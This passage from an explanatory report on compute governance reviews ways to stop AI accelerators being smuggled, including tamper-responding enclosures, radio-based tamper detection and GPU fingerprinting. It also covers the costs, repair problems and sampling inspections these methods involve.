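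To detect a transplant, the chip would have to distinguish its original board from another of the same model. The team noticed slight differences between genuine boards, but would have needed many more boards to establish whether each was unique. They also argue that resoldering even the same component would change the curve, because the solder and flux would differ. They didn't test this, and the *PDNPulse* resoldering experiment suggests the change could be small. But *PDNPulse* had to allow for differences between boards, whereas a chip with a reference for its own board could use a much stricter threshold.

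A licence for the design the team used costs $2,000 and covers a whole family of programmable chips, so it isn't much of an obstacle. Manufacturers would have to build a sensor into other security chips, which they can't do for the CEC1712s already on Ampere cards. *ChipletQuake* (2025) applies similar sensing to packages that contain several pieces of silicon. That might become useful if a manufacturer put a separate root of trust inside the GPU's package.

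### Sealing the chip and the die together

A tamper-responding enclosure detects an attempt to open it and then erases a key or disables the hardware. To prevent a transplant, the enclosure has to contain the compute die as well as the security chip. If it contained only the security chip, the owner could move the whole enclosure without opening it.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes this arrangement for an AI chip and a separate processor that checks how people use it. Tampering would erase the secrets in both chips, including the key that signs their reports, and could also permanently disable the AI chip. If the enclosure only erased the keys, the decoy would have no identity to present, but the accelerator might still work in another country. Disabling the accelerator would remove the reason to smuggle it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying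 Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests the intermediate option of erasing a key that the GPU needs to start.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reviews ways to detect a breach of the enclosure. A common one is a fine conductive mesh in the walls. Cutting the mesh changes its resistance or capacitance. The sensors need a battery to keep working when the owner unplugs the server. Another option is to derive the key from the enclosure's electrical properties, so that damaging the walls destroys the key. This works without a battery, but deriving the key might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. A simpler option is a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows marks when someone opens it, but an inspector has to find them.

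Radio waves could protect a whole server without a mesh. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, put antennas in a server's metal case and recorded how signals travelled between them. Objects inside the case affect the signals, so the system detects tampering by comparing each new measurement with a reference taken when the server was intact. To test this, they used a robot to lower needles through holes in the lid. Over 10 days in one running Dell server, the system reliably detected needles 1 mm thick inserted 40 mm deep. Opening the case and taking out a board would disturb the signals far more.

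*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) reports a follow-up experiment in which the result depended heavily on the equipment. The team tested 250 needle positions in one desktop computer. They missed none with 7 GHz of radio bandwidth, but such a wide band may conflict with radio regulations. With 20 MHz at one frequency, they missed 77.2%. Both tests used a single setting of a panel inside the case that can change how the signals reflect. When the team repeated the 20 MHz test with 50 random panel settings, they missed between 36% and 70%, depending on the setting. The panel also makes the signals harder for an attacker to predict and forge. There were no false alarms, but only because the team set the threshold at the largest difference they had measured without a needle.

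Enclosures have a good record of protecting cryptographic devices. Petrie and Aarne found four with the highest rating under the main US certification scheme, and no public break of any of them. They still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate. An accelerator is also harder to seal than a small cryptographic module, because it can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat. Its enclosure has to let air or liquid carry that heat away without letting tools in.

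### Fingerprinting the compute die

If a verifier could recognise the compute die directly, the security chip's location would matter much less. Tee and Happel tried to do this using tiny manufacturing differences between GPUs of the same model. In their test, many parts of a GPU race to read and increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it differs between GPUs, and the resulting list of numbers serves as a fingerprint.

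The verifier also sends a seed, a number that determines which threads (small streams of instructions) take part and how long they wait. A new seed produces a new fingerprint, so the owner can't replay an old answer. Someone has to record each GPU's answers before it is sold, and the verifier later compares a fresh answer x with a registered one y:

distance = |x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + … + |xₙ − yₙ|

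Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s and ran the test 10 times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. For each GPU and seed, they used eight runs for registration and two for verification. The closest registered fingerprint belonged to the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they ran the test twice and used the better match, the figure rose to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%. Their claim of "up to 100%" accuracy is based on this two-run result.

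The experiment was easier than real verification because every GPU was already on the list, so the software only had to choose the closest match among 24. A real verifier must also reject GPUs that aren't on the list, which requires a maximum acceptable distance. Fingerprints from the same GPU occasionally varied a lot, so a strict limit would reject some genuine GPUs, while a loose one might accept substitutes. A larger test would have to measure both kinds of error on many more GPUs and show that fingerprints still match after transport, restarts, temperature changes and years of use.

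A hostile test would have to show that nobody can predict or simulate a GPU's answer without having the GPU. It would also have to account for owners making the run faster. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a 1% speedup would save 29 milliseconds, more than the roughly 25 milliseconds a signal takes to travel from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen and back by direct fibre. An owner who overclocked the GPU slightly, or found a more efficient way to compute the answer, could therefore hide the detour. Tee and Happel recognise this danger and call for repeated attempts to break the method. They also suggest developing many fingerprinting functions and keeping some secret until the verifier uses them.

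Registration takes time too. If the verifier used each seed once and checked daily for five years, it would need 1,825 seeds. With eight registration runs per seed, each GPU would spend

1,825 × 8 × 2.9 seconds ≈ 11.8 hours

on registration before sale. Weekly checks would reduce this to less than two hours, which seems manageable for such an expensive product.

The H200 belongs to the Hopper generation, which already has a key on the die, so a fingerprint would mainly help if someone extracted that key. It would be more useful on Ampere cards, but Tee and Happel didn't test any. Those cards are already in use, so an official would first have to confirm that each one was where it should be and then register it there.

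### Cost, repairs and access

Fingerprinting needs only software and registration time, while an enclosure adds the cost of hardware to every unit. No published price exists for a tamper-responding enclosure on a current accelerator. Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers might accept a price increase of 1–2% in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level support. On a $30,000 accelerator, those increases would be $300–600, $1,500 and $6,000.

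Repairs are a more serious objection, because an enclosure that nobody may open turns a small fault into a permanent one. Suppose 5% of GPUs need attention each year. The chance that at least one does in a sealed group of eight is

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that the group can keep working after a few failures. With Staat and colleagues' radio system, a technician can instead open the server and then record a new reference. But anyone who can record a new reference can also approve a transplant, so the owner must not be able to do so. Each repair would need a trusted technician or some other independent approval.

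Sensitive sensors may also react to routine maintenance. Mosavirik and Tajik explain that removing a fan or heat spreader can change a chip's impedance, even though neither part is connected to its power wiring. Even if each of 10,000 servers had only one false alarm every ten years, there would be almost three a day. Erasing a key each time would destroy the identities of many chips that nobody had tampered with. Sending an inspector instead would preserve those identities, but it would give a dishonest owner time to use the chip or prepare an explanation.

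One-time checks have the further difficulty that someone has to get to the boards. An owner may reasonably object to strangers opening servers that hold customers' data, and some electrical measurements would require switching the machines off. However, inspectors don't have to examine every board. If 10% of a large group are decoys and an inspection always recognises one, a random sample of 22 finds at least one with probability

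1 − 0.9²² ≈ 90%

If only 1% are decoys, the probability falls to about 20%. Sampling is therefore much better at exposing a large smuggling operation than at finding a few missing accelerators.

An inspector with that much access may not need to find out whether a security chip has moved. They could connect a trusted computer to each accelerator and have the accelerator run a demanding calculation, which a dead GPU on a scrap board could not do. This would also work on Ampere cards. It would show how many working accelerators were present, though it would not prove that a particular card was the registered one.
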